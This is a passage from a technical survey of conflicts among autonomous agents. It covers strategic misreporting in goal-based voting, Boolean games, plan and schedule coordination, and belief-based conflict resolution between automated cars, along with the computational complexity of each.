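| "or" | narrowing can help, widening can't | neither helps |
| exclusive "or" | both can help | both can help |

An agent may want the church or the park, or both. Each place appears in two of its three acceptable combinations, so each gets a support of 2/3. If the agent reports that it wants both, each figure rises to 1, which is why narrowing works. Under 2sMaj, narrowing makes no difference here because the honest goal already becomes a ballot for both places. A goal built with "and" already gives full support to every answer it requires, so an agent with such a goal cannot add support by narrowing it. But Camille's goal cannot be written with "and" alone, so a group that allowed only such goals would lose the flexibility that goal-based voting was meant to provide.

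Misreporting can also help everyone. When all three friends want to visit exactly one place, and one of them reports that only the church will do, support for the church rises to 5/3. TrueMaj then accepts the church alone, and everyone is satisfied. Under EMaj and 2sMaj, two friends would have to name the same place to get this result. If all three friends misreported in this way and each named a different place, every rule would again reject all three places. The friends may therefore have to coordinate outside the vote to avoid the bad result by misreporting.

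Novaro and colleagues prove that working out whether an agent can gain by misreporting its goal is PP-hard under EMaj and 2sMaj. This difficulty gives a small group little protection against misreporting, since an agent voting on three questions has only 255 possible goal sets to try.

Under approval voting, agents gain nothing by misreporting their goals if they care only about whether the outcome meets them. An honest report already supports every outcome the agent accepts and no others. Misreporting can help if agents also care how close an unacceptable outcome comes to their goal, measured by the number of questions on which it differs from their nearest acceptable outcome. An agent may then support an outcome that narrowly misses its goal to prevent a worse one.

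### Voting again after seeing the result

If agents can see the result and revise their reported goals one at a time, the process may never settle. Ade constructs a case with four agents in which two of them take turns changing their reports. Under EMaj and TrueMaj, the result goes from 000 to 100, 101, 001 and back to 000. Each change replaces a result that fails the true goal of the agent making it with one that meets that goal.

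Iterative approval voting always ends if agents are pessimistic, judging a set of tied outcomes by the worst one. If they are optimistic and judge it by the best one, voting can cycle unless they keep supporting their true goals and change their votes only where this affects the current result. If they judge it by the average, even these restrictions do not guarantee that voting ends. Ade and Novaro analyse the optimistic and pessimistic cases in *Iterative Goal-Based Approval Voting*.

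Ade also simulated approval voting for 500 random groups of three agents with three questions, using agents that judge by the average. Only 26 groups had an agent with a reason to change its goal, and all 26 settled within two rounds. Total satisfaction rose in almost 70% of these groups and fell in about 15%. Random goals probably make agreement look easier than it is, because half of all outcomes meet such a goal on average. About two-thirds of groups of three would therefore have an outcome that met every agent's goal from the start.

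The 2018 model leaves out links between questions, such as a budget that covers only two visits, and the 2018 paper left open which constraints its majority rules respect. Chingoma, Grandi and Novaro (2024) study votes with such links in *Proportionality for Constrained Public Decisions*, though not goal-based voting itself. They examine when the result can reflect voters' opinions in proportion to their numbers, and find that standard conditions for proportional representation can be guaranteed only in restricted cases.

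## Agents that choose their actions separately

Agents that act separately each decide only their own part of the outcome, with no voting rule to combine their choices into one decision, so the parts may not fit together. Two parties who both want a contract can each leave it unsigned because the other has not signed. A truck company and a shipping company can each plan a sensible order of work and then wait for each other indefinitely.

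### Boolean games and Nash equilibrium

Paul Harrenstein and co-authors introduced Boolean games in 2001. A Boolean game has a set of true-or-false variables, each controlled by exactly one agent. An agent's strategy assigns true or false to every variable it controls. Its goal, as in goal-based voting, is a logical formula, which may include variables that other agents control. All the agents choose simultaneously. An agent's payoff is 1 if the combined choices make its formula true and 0 otherwise.

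The original Boolean games had two players with opposite goals, so exactly one of them succeeded. In *Boolean games revisited*, Bonzon, Lagasquie-Schiex and colleagues allow any number of agents and any goals, including goals that the agents can all achieve together. Writing the goals as formulas also keeps the description of a large game short. Ten agents with one Boolean variable each have 1,024 possible outcomes, and a full table would list ten payoffs for each outcome, while a Boolean game needs only ten formulas.

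A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no agent gains by changing its own choice alone. Bonzon and colleagues prove that a combination of choices in a Boolean game is an equilibrium exactly when every agent either has reached its goal or could not reach it by changing only its own variables. Any outcome that satisfies everyone is therefore an equilibrium, so agents whose goals can all be satisfied together have at least one. But an outcome in which no agent has reached its goal is also an equilibrium if no agent could reach its goal by changing only its own variables.

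### Two parties who both want to sign

Suppose two parties each decide whether to sign a contract, and both have the goal s₁ ∧ s₂, where s₁ means that the first party signs and s₂ means that the second does.

| | Second party signs | Second party does not sign |
|---|---|---|
| **First party signs** | both succeed | both fail |
| **First party does not sign** | both fail | both fail |

If both parties sign, the outcome is an equilibrium because both have what they want. If neither signs, the outcome is also an equilibrium, since a party that signed alone would still have no contract. If only one signs, the outcome is not an equilibrium, because the other gains by signing.

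The number of bad equilibria grows quickly with the number of parties, even when they all want the same thing. If a contract needs ten signatures, any outcome with at least two missing is an equilibrium, because no single party can complete the contract. These make up 1,013 of the 1,024 possible outcomes.

Bonzon and colleagues analyze a game with the same structure and argue that rational agents will avoid the bad equilibrium. Signing weakly dominates not signing because it does at least as well whatever the other party does, and better if the other party signs. If both parties discard dominated strategies, both sign. This works because payoffs in the model depend only on whether a goal is met, so signing costs nothing. If each party had to pay a lawyer before signing, a party that signed alone would be worse off than one that had not signed. Neither choice would then dominate the other,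 and both equilibria would remain.

The supplier and the buyer cannot use dominance to choose either, since the better day for each depends on the day the other chooses. Their game has two equilibria, one for each day. A missed delivery is not an equilibrium, because either company could fix it by changing its day, but it can still happen when they choose at the same time.

Separate choices cannot produce a conflict if every agent uses a winning strategy, meaning one that achieves the agent's goal whatever the others do. In Bonzon and colleagues' version of the prisoner's dilemma, a prisoner goes free if he denounces his accomplices or if nobody denounces anyone, so denouncing them is a winning strategy for each prisoner. In the signing and delivery examples, no agent has a winning strategy.

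### Plans that wait for each other

Agents often have to choose the order of several actions, and each agent's order can be sound until someone combines it with the others. Yadati Narasimha (2013), in *Coordinating Autonomous Planning and Scheduling*, gives an example from the supply of an oil rig. A truck brings crude oil to a ship, which carries it towards a refinery. The ship also brings diesel back for the rig, and the truck collects it. Let the truck company be agent A and the shipping company agent B:

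- **a1:** the truck brings the crude oil to the ship.
- **a2:** the truck collects the diesel from the ship.
- **b1:** the ship carries the crude oil away.
- **b2:** the ship brings the diesel.

Task a1 must come before b1, because the ship cannot carry oil it has not received. Task b2 must come before a2, because the truck cannot collect diesel that has not arrived. Nothing else restricts the order, so each company has two possible plans:

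| | B plans b1, then b2 | B plans b2, then b1 |
|---|---|---|
| **A plans a1, then a2** | works | works |
| **A plans a2, then a1** | deadlock | works |

In the deadlock, a2 must come before a1 under A's plan, a1 before b1 because of the oil, b1 before b2 under B's plan, and b2 before a2 because of the diesel. The four tasks form a cycle, so none can start, and the truck waits for diesel while the ship waits for crude oil.

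The two companies would still pass Ekenberg's conflict test in both orders, because every plan works with at least one of the other company's plans.

Requiring A to do a1 first removes the bottom row of the table. Both remaining combinations work, so B can choose either order without telling A. Requiring B to do b2 first would work equally well and leave the choice to A.

Constraining only one agent does not solve the supplier and buyer's problem. If the supplier must deliver on Tuesday, the buyer can still choose Monday. In general, constraints that let agents choose separately must reduce the table to a block of rows and columns in which every cell works. The truck and the ship have a block with two cells, but the supplier and the buyer have only single cells, as do the two parties to the contract, so a constraint has to fix both agents' choices.

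### The fewest constraints that make all plans compatible

Jeroen Valk, Adriaan ter Mors, Cees Witteveen and colleagues studied how to find such constraints for any number of agents. *Framework and Complexity Results for Coordinating Non-cooperative Planning Agents* (Steenhuisen, Witteveen and colleagues, 2006) is about agents such as competing transport companies and independent hospital departments, which want to plan without interference and without having to revise their plans afterwards.

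In their framework, each agent has a set of tasks, and some tasks must come before others. An agent's plan is any ordering of its own tasks that respects the required order among them. The ordering can be partial, leaving some tasks free to happen in either order. A set of tasks is coordinated if every combination of the agents' plans can be merged into a joint plan without changing any of them, which means that no combination may create a cycle. If the tasks are not coordinated, the designer can add constraints before planning begins. Each constraint orders two tasks of the same agent, so an agent can obey its constraints without knowing anything about the others' plans.

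A designer can always find such a set of constraints by putting all the tasks in one order that meets every requirement and telling each agent to do its own tasks in that order. This order is easy to compute, but it leaves the agents nothing to decide. The plan-coordination problem is to find the smallest sufficient set of constraints.

A deadlock can involve agents that never deal with each other directly. Steenhuisen and colleagues give an example with four agents in a row, each with one task in an outward chain and one in a return chain. If the first agent plans its return task before its outward task, and the third plans its outward task before its return task, their plans form a cycle through the second agent's tasks, whatever order the second agent chooses. Adding one constraint to each of three agents is enough to coordinate all four. Two constraints would not be enough, because any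 two agents without a constraint could choose opposite orders and create a cycle.

Agents in longer supply chains keep some freedom in the same way. In the full oil example, eight transport companies serve one rig and three refineries. After Yadati Narasimha adds five constraints, three of the companies can choose whether to transport crude oil or diesel first, whereas a central plan would fix the order for all eight.

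Minimizing the constraints is very hard in the worst case. Even checking that a set of tasks is coordinated requires ruling out a cycle in every combination of plans. This check is coNP-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems whose "no" answers are easy to verify. Here, a single combination that forms a cycle is enough to verify a "no". Finding the fewest constraints is harder still, because a computer must search through possible sets of constraints and run this check on each. That problem is complete for the class Σ₂ᵖ, one level above NP.

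Steenhuisen and colleagues show how the difficulty depends on the number of tasks and agents:

| Restriction | Checking that no plans can clash | Finding the fewest constraints |
|---|---|---|
| None | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| At most 3 tasks per agent | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| At most 4 tasks per agent | coNP-complete | in Σ₂ᵖ, exact difficulty unknown |
| At most 7 tasks per agent | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
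| A fixed number of agents, at least 3 | polynomial time | NP-complete |

A few agents with many tasks are therefore easier to check than many agents with four tasks each. Yadati Narasimha proves that the check takes polynomial time whenever no agent has a required order among its own tasks, as with the truck and the ship. Finding the smallest set of constraints is still NP-complete for such tasks, although it takes polynomial time for a narrower class. Valk shows that an efficient method is unlikely even to come within a constant factor of the minimum in every case.

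Finding one workable joint order is easy in this framework, so the difficulty comes from guaranteeing that the agents can choose freely. Finding the fewest constraints stays in the same complexity class when the designer can also choose who does which task, but the problem moves up another level of complexity if the guarantee must hold for every possible assignment of tasks.

### Time windows for separate schedules

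Agents' plans can put tasks in a compatible order and still conflict in their timing. The truck may correctly plan to collect the diesel after the ship brings it, but arrive a day too early. Luke Hunsberger's temporal decoupling, first published in 2002, adds constraints on when each agent may act, so that any schedules the agents choose within those limits will be compatible.

The method describes a schedule as a set of time points with limits on the differences between them. Suppose the truck leaves for the port at time *a*, the drive takes two hours, and the ship sails at time *b*. With times in hours after midnight, the link between the two companies is

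b − a ≥ 2

Decoupling replaces this link with a separate limit for each company, measured on a shared clock. In one of Yadati Narasimha's schedules, the truck must leave between midnight and 1:00 and the ship must sail between 3:00 and 4:00. The ship therefore always sails at least two hours after the truck leaves, which satisfies the original link, and neither company needs to know when the other will leave. The ship can sail at any time in its window, but sailing at 4:30 could delay the next company in the chain.

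This independence rules out some schedules that would have worked. Suppose the only other limits are that the truck cannot leave before midnight and the ship must sail by 4:00. The truck could then leave at 0:30 and the ship at 2:30, but the ship's window excludes this. If the truck's window is *k* hours long, the ship's can be at most 2 − k hours long, and the windows keep this share of the workable combinations:

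k(2 − k) / 2

The share is at most one half, which it reaches when k = 1. The two windows add up to two hours for every k, so the designer can move flexibility from one company to the other without changing the total. In *Decoupling the Multiagent Disjunctive Temporal Problem*, Boerkoel and Durfee found in experiments with a more general kind of schedule that how much flexibility agents lose depends on how closely their schedules are linked.

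Hunsberger's method finds a decoupling in polynomial time, but it accepts any windows that work and does not try to restrict the agents as little as possible. It is therefore not fully comparable with finding the fewest constraints for plans, which is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. The method also assumes that an agent can do any number of tasks at once. Yadati Narasimha proves that coordinating schedules becomes NP-complete when agents have limited capacity, even if each agent does one task at a time and every task takes the same amount of time.

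A designer can also leave one agent dependent on the others. *Distributing the Control of a Temporal Network among Multiple Agents* (Hunsberger, 2003) examines this option. If the truck company reports its departure and the ship sails at least two hours later, the truck can leave at any time up to 2:00. This keeps every workable combination, but the ship's crew cannot fix a sailing time until the message arrives. *Distributed Algorithms for Solving the Multiagent Temporal Decoupling Problem* (Boerkoel and Durfee, 2011) notes that communication between scheduling agents may be uncertain or costly and that agents may want privacy. Under those conditions, fixed windows may be worth the lost flexibility.

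### One plan for everyone's goals

A central planner can look for a single course of action that achieves every agent's goal, instead of making separate choices safe. Tennenholtz and Moses, in *On Cooperation in a Multi-Entity Model*, call this the cooperative goal achievement problem. They describe the world as a collection of simple machines, each with a finite number of states, such as the possible positions of a boat or a door. The agents' actions change these states, and the problem is to determine whether some sequence of joint actions leads every agent to its goal.

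In one example, Alice, Bob and Chris are on one side of a lake. Alice and Bob want to go to X on the other side, and Chris wants to go to Y. Their boat holds four people and needs at least two to row it. All three can row to Y, where Chris gets off, and Alice and Bob can then row to X. Chris cannot row the boat alone, so a planner that worked on each goal separately might leave him behind.

A central planner would also solve the earlier examples by telling both parties to sign, or by giving the supplier and the buyer the same day, but it needs a lot of information to do this. Tennenholtz and Moses assume that everyone knows all the goals and sees every change in the world at once. They prove that deciding whether a suitable sequence exists is PSPACE-complete. The class PSPACE contains both NP and Σ₂ᵖ. The problem is hard because the model can describe complicated worlds compactly and a successful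 sequence may be extremely long, whereas in plan coordination the difficulty comes from the agents' freedom.

A plan that achieves every goal may still give some agents a reason to abandon it. No one in the boat can gain by leaving the plan alone, because one person cannot row. But Alice and Bob could save effort by leaving Chris behind and rowing straight to X. Tennenholtz and Moses therefore define several kinds of stability:

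- **Trivial stability:** no other solution is better for one agent and at least as good for all the others.
- **Rational stability:** no group of agents has a strategy that makes one of its members better off and none worse off, whatever the agents outside the group do.
- **Stability against deviations:** no group can improve its position in this way while the others continue with the plan.

The third condition implies the second, and the second implies the first. The boat plan meets only the first. No plan that takes Chris to Y meets the second, since Alice and Bob can always do better without him. Checking for a Nash equilibrium would not reveal this weakness, because the check covers only changes by one agent at a time.

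Central plans can also break down when an agent fails. If Alice drops out, Bob and Chris can reach Y, but Bob cannot row on to X alone. A fourth person who wanted to go to X would solve this problem. Deciding whether the remaining agents can always reach their goals despite a limited number of failures is PSPACE-complete, just as it is without failures.

### Intentions chosen in equilibrium

Agents can also consider each other's intentions without sharing a plan. In *Intentions in Equilibrium*, Grant, Kraus and Wooldridge model agents that choose what to do by comparing the value of the results with the cost of their own actions. In one example, Alice and Bob each want to park near their office, where there are two spaces. Parking is worth 100 to each. Using the easier space costs 10, and using the other costs 25.

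If Alice and Bob ignore each other, both choose the easier parking space, which holds only one car. Both could reach their goals, because either space would do for either of them, but they clash when each makes the choice that would be best alone. If they take each other's intentions into account, there are two equilibria. In the first, Alice takes the easier space and gains 90, while Bob takes the other space and gains 75. In the second, they swap.

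Equilibrium therefore rules out the clash but does not determine which space Alice and Bob should each take. If each expects the other to take the easier space, both will drive to the harder one. Like the supplier and the buyer, they need an agreement or something similar to settle on one equilibrium. Once both expect the same arrangement, neither gains by leaving it, so even the one with the harder space has a reason to comply.

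An equilibrium may not exist when goals clash. In another of Grant and colleagues' examples, Alice wants to go to the pub unless Bob will be there, while Bob wants to go only if Alice is there. Whatever they intend, one of them would rather do something else. (Their model also lets agents disagree about what their actions will achieve, which changes what counts as an equilibrium.)

### What coordination costs in freedom of choice

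The truck and the ship show how the remedies differ, since each company starts with two possible orders:

| Remedy | Orders left to the truck | Orders left to the ship | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Constraint on the truck** | 1 | 2 | a designer who knows both companies' tasks |
| **General rule against idling** | 1 | 1 | both companies obey the rule |
| **Central plan** | 1 | 1 | a planner whom both companies obey |
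| **Comparing plans afterwards** | 2, unless they clash | 2, unless they clash | shared plans and a company willing to change |

The rule against idling is Yadati Narasimha's example of a social law, a general rule that applies to every situation, as traffic rules do. If no company may wait while it has work it could do, the truck must start with the crude oil and the ship with the diesel, so they cannot deadlock. Nobody has to design a new rule for each case, but this one restricts both companies when restricting one would be enough. It can also restrict agents for no benefit, as in Yadati Narasimha's example of three agents whose six tasks cannot form a cycle in any order, where the rule would still determine what some of them do first.

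If the companies communicate, both can plan freely and give up something only if their plans clash. But they have to reveal their plans, which competitors may refuse to do, and one of them must be willing to change. Payment can help decide which one changes. Yadati Narasimha outlines an auction in which each company names its price for accepting a constraint, and the client imposes the constraint on one of them. The companies keep control of what they accept, but an auction or negotiation can end without a deal, whereas constraints added in advance guarantee a workable result.

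The number of constraints is only a rough measure of lost freedom. An agent with three tasks can do them one at a time in six orders. Two constraints that put task 1 before task 2 and task 2 before task 3 leave one order, but two that put task 1 before each of the others leave two. The count also doesn't reflect how much a constraint inconveniences each agent. If the truck had to make a second trip to the port whenever it delivered the crude oil first, while the ship had no preference, the ship should be the one constrained. Constraining either agent takes one constraint, so a method that only minimizes the number of constraints would not distinguish between the two solutions.

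## Conflicts that depend on what each agent believes

Agents that choose separately may also be unsure what situation they are in. Damm and colleagues study this problem for two automated cars that can send each other messages. Car A is driving on a two-lane highway towards an obstacle in its lane, and car B is approaching from behind in the left lane. A must change lanes to pass the obstacle, and the best time to do so depends on B's speed. A's radar indicates that B is fast, but its lidar, which measures distance with laser light, indicates that B is slow.

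### Clashes of goals and believed conflicts

Damm and colleagues define fully informed agents as being in conflict only when their goals cannot be satisfied together. By this definition, the supplier and the buyer are not in conflict.

A car usually has to act before it has complete information. Damm and colleagues therefore define a second kind of conflict, which depends on a car's beliefs, meaning the situations its software treats as possible. Some of these conflicts disappear once the cars share information, without either car giving up a goal.

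Traffic researchers use "conflict" more narrowly, to mean that two road users will soon collide unless one changes course. Two cars at a safe distance can still have a believed conflict over which should go first.

### Goals that extend over time

A lane change takes several steps, so a goal has to describe a whole sequence of states. Damm and colleagues write goals in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for statements about what holds over time. Its main operators are:

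| Formula | Meaning | Example for car A |
|---|---|---|
| G p | p always holds | G ¬collision: A never collides |
| F p | p holds eventually | F changed: A changes lanes at some point |
| X p | p holds at the next step | X changed: A has changed lanes by the next step |
| p U q | q holds eventually, and p holds until then | ¬changed U passed: A stays in its lane until B has passed |

Each car also has a weight for every combination of its goals. If a car cannot achieve all its goals, it aims for the achievable combination with the highest weight. For example, a car that cannot both change lanes and avoid a collision would stay in its lane if avoiding collisions had the greater weight.

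### Possible worlds and winning strategies

A possible world is a complete account of how things might be, including a past, a current state and the futures that could follow from the actions of A, B and their surroundings. Agent A sorts its evidence into the largest consistent sets, and each set supports a group of possible worlds. The radar and lidar readings cannot both be true, so A has one group of worlds in which B is fast and another in which B is slow.

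A strategy determines what a car does at each step, given what it believes has happened so far. A winning strategy achieves the car's goals in every world the car considers possible. Suppose A only wants to drive slowly and comfortably without a collision, and assumes that B wants to avoid a collision too. A can then stay in its lane until B has passed. This works at either speed, so A doesn't need to know which sensor is right.

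Now suppose A wants to get around the obstacle. If B is fast, A wants to change lanes just after B passes, and if B is slow, A wants to go first.

| A's strategy | B is fast | B is slow |
|---|---|---|
| **Change lanes after B passes** | achieves A's goals | fails |
| **Change lanes before B passes** | fails | achieves A's goals |

A has a winning strategy for each group of worlds, but no single strategy wins in both. The table has the same pattern as the one for the supplier and the buyer, except that an unknown fact replaces the other agent's choice.

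The strategy "go first if B is slow, and otherwise wait" would not help A, because A cannot tell whether B is slow. In *A Doxastic Characterisation of Autonomous Decisive Systems*, Rakow (2022) makes explicit that a strategy can guide a car only if it prescribes the same action in every state the car might currently be in.

A strategy that wins in every world an agent considers possible may still fail in the real one. If both sensors wrongly indicated that B was slow, A would find no conflict and might pull out in front of a fast car. Searching for believed conflicts can therefore miss real dangers as well as raise false alarms.

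### The definition of a believed conflict

The formal test first finds the strategies that would work for A if B helped. It then checks whether any of them would still work if B pursued its own goals.

Let 𝓜 be the set of worlds that A considers possible. A joint strategy (α, β) gives A the part α and B the part β. The test uses two sets of joint strategies:

- **W_A** contains those that achieve one of A's best achievable combinations of goals in every world in 𝓜.
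- **W_B(M)** contains those that achieve one of B's best achievable combinations in a particular world M, according to what A believes about B's goals.

A believes that it is in a possible conflict with B exactly when

∀(α, β′) ∈ W_A ∃M ∈ 𝓜 ∃(α′, β) ∈ W_B(M) such that (α, β) does not achieve Φ_A ∪ Φ_B in M.

Here Φ_A and Φ_B are the combinations of goals that the two joint strategies achieve. In words, whichever strategy A picks, there is a possible world in which B could sensibly do something that prevents the cars from achieving both combinations.

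A has no believed conflict if at least one of its strategies works with everything B might sensibly do. The truck company from the oil example has such a strategy, because delivering the crude oil first works with either of the ship's plans. The buyer has no such strategy, because whichever day it staffs its dock, the supplier may come on the other day. The buyer therefore has a believed conflict with the supplier even if it knows all the facts and both companies' goals.

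The definition thus covers uncertainty about both the facts and the other agent's choice, and it includes conflicts between agents whose goals can be satisfied together. It describes only a possible conflict, since the supplier and the buyer might still choose the same day. Unlike in a Nash equilibrium, B's part of a joint strategy need not be its best response to what A actually does.

Whether A has a believed conflict depends largely on the assumption that B pursues its own goals. If A treated B as an enemy, it would have a believed conflict whenever B was close enough to swerve into it. Damm and colleagues avoid this by assuming that B acts sensibly. But if B cannot achieve any of its goals, perhaps because it can no longer avoid a crash, A must allow for anything B might do.

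### Four steps to resolve a conflict

Damm and colleagues propose four steps, each requiring more cooperation and leaving the cars less privacy than the one before. The cars move to the next step only if the conflict remains.

| Step | What it can resolve | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| **1. Share observations** | missing or contradictory evidence about the situation | B reveals information such as its speed |
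| **2. Share strategies** | uncertainty about what B will do next | B reveals part of its plan |
| **3. Share goals** | a risk that B will act against A's goals | A reveals a goal, and B accepts limits on its actions |
| **4. Agree which goals to give up** | goals that the cars cannot all achieve | at least one car gives up a goal |

In the first step, B reports that it is fast. A trusts this report more than its own sensors, so it discards the worlds in which B is slow. Changing lanes after B passes then becomes a winning strategy.

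Knowing B's current speed may not be enough to resolve the conflict, because if B is still far away, it could brake so hard that A would prefer to go first. In the second step, A asks whether B plans to slow down, and B replies that it does not. Similarly, the supplier could resolve its conflict with the buyer by announcing its delivery day.

If B does not disclose its plan, A can ask it to respect A's goals instead. A wants B to stay fast, and B agrees to adopt this as a goal. A can again discard the worlds in which B slows down. B keeps the rest of its plan private but is no longer free to slow down.

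An earlier version of the work, *Justification Based Reasoning in Dynamic Conflict Resolution* (2019), describes the steps as ordered levels of privacy. That order may not suit every agent. A freight company might readily disclose its goal of delivering by Wednesday but refuse to disclose its route, which is part of its strategy.

The fourth step resolves goals that still clash after the cars have shared information. Suppose both cars want to avoid a collision and drive fast, and A also wants to change lanes immediately. These five goals form 32 possible combinations, including the empty one. The cars choose the combination with the highest joint weight among those they can achieve together. Here, both avoid a collision and B drives fast, while A gives up driving fast and changing lanes immediately. B has priority because it is already in the fast lane.

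Damm and colleagues say that the joint weights must reflect moral and legal considerations, but they do not propose weights for real traffic. Because the weights determine who gives way, the hardest part of resolving a genuine clash remains unsettled.

The order of the steps can prevent unnecessary sacrifices. If the cars started by negotiating over goals, A might agree to stay behind the obstacle even though a report of B's speed would have let both cars achieve all their goals. But the first three steps work only if A can rely on what B reports. In the model, every message arrives, and the example assumes that A trusts B. B could report that it was fast, whatever its real speed, in order to pass first.

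### Tracing a conflict to its evidence

Before A can ask for useful information, it has to know which evidence led to the conflict. Damm and colleagues therefore label each statement with its source:

radar: B is fast

lidar: B is slow

A source may be a sensor, a message, a rule or a goal, and a car must accept either all the information from a source or none of it. A justification graph shows how the car combines its sources. Arrows lead from each combined body of information to its parts, and the graph has no loops. Each body of information must be consistent, so if B's speed matters, none can include both the radar and the lidar readings, which disagree about it. If A only has to stay in its lane, it can ignore the disagreement and treat both groups of worlds as one.

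Suppose that A combines three statements:

- **Radar:** B is fast.
- **Map:** the road has two lanes.
- **Rule:** if B is fast, it will pass A before A reaches the obstacle.

A concludes that B will pass first. To find the reasons for this conclusion, a program adds its opposite, "B will not pass first", to the three statements, so that the four statements contradict each other. The program looks within them for a minimal contradictory set, one that becomes consistent if any statement is removed. This set contains the radar reading, the rule and the added statement, but not the map. The radar reading and the rule therefore justify the conclusion. If the conclusion creates a conflict, A should check B's speed, not the number of lanes.

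Damm and colleagues prove that several sources can form one body of information exactly when all their statements can be true together. The proof covers statements about the world but not statements about beliefs. With this restriction, an ordinary logic solver can check whether the statements are compatible. The researchers knew of no efficient solver for their full logic.

### The case study with Yices

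To test the approach, Damm and colleagues wrote a program that uses Yices, a solver that determines whether a set of logical constraints can all hold at once. The program follows this procedure:

1. Build the groups of possible worlds from A's information.
2. List the strategies that would achieve A's best combination of goals with B's help.
3. Test each strategy against the strategies B might follow. Discard those that fail, and record the evidence behind each failure.
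4. If no strategy remains, use this evidence to attempt the first step of resolution. Repeat the test with any new information, and move to the next step if the conflict remains.

In the case study, two cars on a two-lane highway move between discrete positions and can change lanes or drive forward at different speeds. The model has a separate copy of each variable for every point in time, so a sequence of moves becomes one large set of constraints. Each consistent body of evidence has its own version of the model, and the four steps of resolution add constraints, such as B's report that it will slow down.

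Yices tests a strategy by looking for a counterexample. It checks whether the constraints that describe the strategy can all hold while the goals fail. If they can, Yices has found a case in which the strategy fails. Otherwise, the strategy achieves the goals in every case the model allows.

The program could identify contradictions and apply the proposed checks to variations of this toy example. Damm and colleagues report no running times, success rates or comparisons with other methods. The case study shows that a program can do this analysis, but not that a car could do it fast enough in traffic or that the four steps would resolve most conflicts there.

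Speed could be a serious problem because the procedure examines strategies one by one. If A has four possible actions at each of five steps, it can follow 1,024 fixed sequences. If it can also react to a signal with two possible values before each action after the first, it has 4³¹ strategies, or about 4.6 billion billion. Damm and colleagues say they designed the algorithm to illustrate the method, not to be efficient.

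Damm and colleagues prove that the procedure ends, but their proof relies on assumptions they call artificial. The variables, actions and time horizon must be finite, and A's observations must not change while the program runs. New information must only rule out possible worlds, and the cars must not reopen settled goals. The model also ignores deadlocks in the exchange itself, such as when A cannot answer B until B has answered A. Even when the procedure ends, it may not find a resolution without an outside arbiter, so Damm and colleagues suggest adding time limits and monitors.

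### Limits of the model and later work

The model covers two agents and treats any others as part of the environment. A can turn to a different car if it fails to reach an agreement with B, but the definition does not cover conflicts that arise only from the combined choices of three cars.

The model also has no probabilities. A strategy must succeed in every possible world, so one faulty sensor can create a believed conflict even if the car has good reason to doubt the sensor's reading. The University of Oldenburg's *Publications* lists a later article, from 2022, by two of the five researchers, Paul Kröger and Martin Fränzle, on a Bayesian model of justified belief under imprecise observation. The group has also studied when to give people information and how to time explanations in automated vehicles.

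Damm and colleagues analyze beliefs at a single moment. Rakow adds a function that turns a car's past observations and current knowledge into its present belief. In one example, a car wants to turn left across the path of an oncoming car. It can turn safely if the oncoming car is fast enough to clear the junction first. The turning car assumes red cars are fast and blue cars are slow, but its sensor swaps the two colors at a distance, so it starts with a false belief about the other car's speed. After one move it is close enough to see the right color, and it corrects its belief before it has to decide whether to turn.

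In another version, the sensor always swaps the colors. A designer could get the right behavior by programming the car to turn whenever it believes the other car is slow. But each time it turned, its own beliefs would imply a crash. Rakow therefore holds that a car that decides autonomously must choose actions its current beliefs support, and must do at least as well as it could by acting directly on its observations. A computer can determine at the design stage whether any way of forming beliefs would meet these requirements.

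In the 2022 model, one car must succeed whatever its environment does. This guarantee is stronger than the one in the 2019 definition, but the model treats other drivers as part of an adversarial environment, without goals of their own. It therefore does not show how two cars should reach an agreement.

Rakow (2023), in *Framing Relevance for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, treats information as relevant to a car if the car would do worse without it. At a pedestrian crossing, the color of people's shirts doesn't affect whether a car should slow down. The number of pedestrians may matter if saving time is also one of the car's goals, because a large group could make a detour worthwhile. The same idea could reduce how much private information is revealed when agents share observations, since B would need to report only what could improve A's decision.

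Neither the 2019 model nor Rakow's 2023 framework represents beliefs about other agents' beliefs. In the 2019 model, A assumes that B's beliefs match one of the worlds that A considers possible. If A is certain that there is an obstacle ahead, A cannot consider that B may not have noticed it. A may then expect B to leave room for a lane change when B sees no reason for A to leave its lane.

Rakow leaves out beliefs about beliefs because they would make the model more complex, and because safety-critical systems usually rely on cautious assumptions. Caution can prevent a crash without resolving a conflict. For example, if two cars meet at a junction and each waits in case the other moves, neither gets through.

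## Checking for conflicts before the agents run

Designers can check for conflicts before the agents run, while rules and goals are still easy to change. The right check depends on how the agents will decide. Designers can compare fixed specifications with a theorem prover, test the agenda if the agents will vote by majority, or examine the equilibria of the agents' game if they will choose separately. Requirements engineers also search for circumstances in which compatible goals clash.

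### Theorem proving on agent specifications

Ekenberg's conflict test takes two specifications and the correspondence assertions that link them. A theorem prover, a program that searches for logical proofs, looks for a state of the first agent that fits no state of the second. If it finds one, the designer can see the specific conflict, such as a Saturday delivery to a closed dock. If it proves that no such state exists, the agents are conflict-free in that order, and the designer repeats the test with the agents swapped.

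The supplier and the buyer have only nine pairs of states, but each new fact can double the number of states. An agent with 40 independent facts has about 1.1 trillion states. Ekenberg keeps the problem finite by assuming a finite number of objects. With five days and 100 crates, for example, "every crate arrives on some day" becomes a long but ordinary formula about 500 facts.

Under this assumption, Ekenberg treats the test as a problem in second-order propositional logic, where a formula can refer to all or some ways of assigning true and false. The definition of conflict-free has this form because every state of the first agent must have a matching state of the second. So once the rules are written as formulas about single facts, the test belongs to the class Π₂ᵖ, the counterpart of Σ₂ᵖ. Solving a problem in Π₂ᵖ means deciding whether every choice of one kind has a suitable partner of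 another kind, where a computer can check each pair quickly.

The test is also as hard as anything in that class. Endriss, Grandi and Porello (2012), in *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation*, note that it is Π₂ᵖ-complete to decide whether a formula of the form ∀x ∃y φ(x, y) is true. A short construction turns any such formula into two agents:

- The first agent has the facts x and no rules.
- The second agent has a copy x′ of those facts, the further facts y, and the single rule φ(x′, y).
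- The assertions make each fact in x′ true exactly when its original in x is true.

These agents are conflict-free exactly when every choice of x leaves some y that makes φ true. The general test is therefore Π₂ᵖ-complete.

Ekenberg reports that the problem becomes NP-complete if the assertions take a restricted form. One restriction that has this effect is to define every fact about the second agent in terms of the first, as in the delivery example. The supplier's state then determines the buyer's, so the prover needs no second search. It only has to check whether the supplier's rules and the assertions can hold while one of the buyer's rules fails. Strictly speaking, finding a conflict is then NP-complete, and proving that there is none is coNP-complete.

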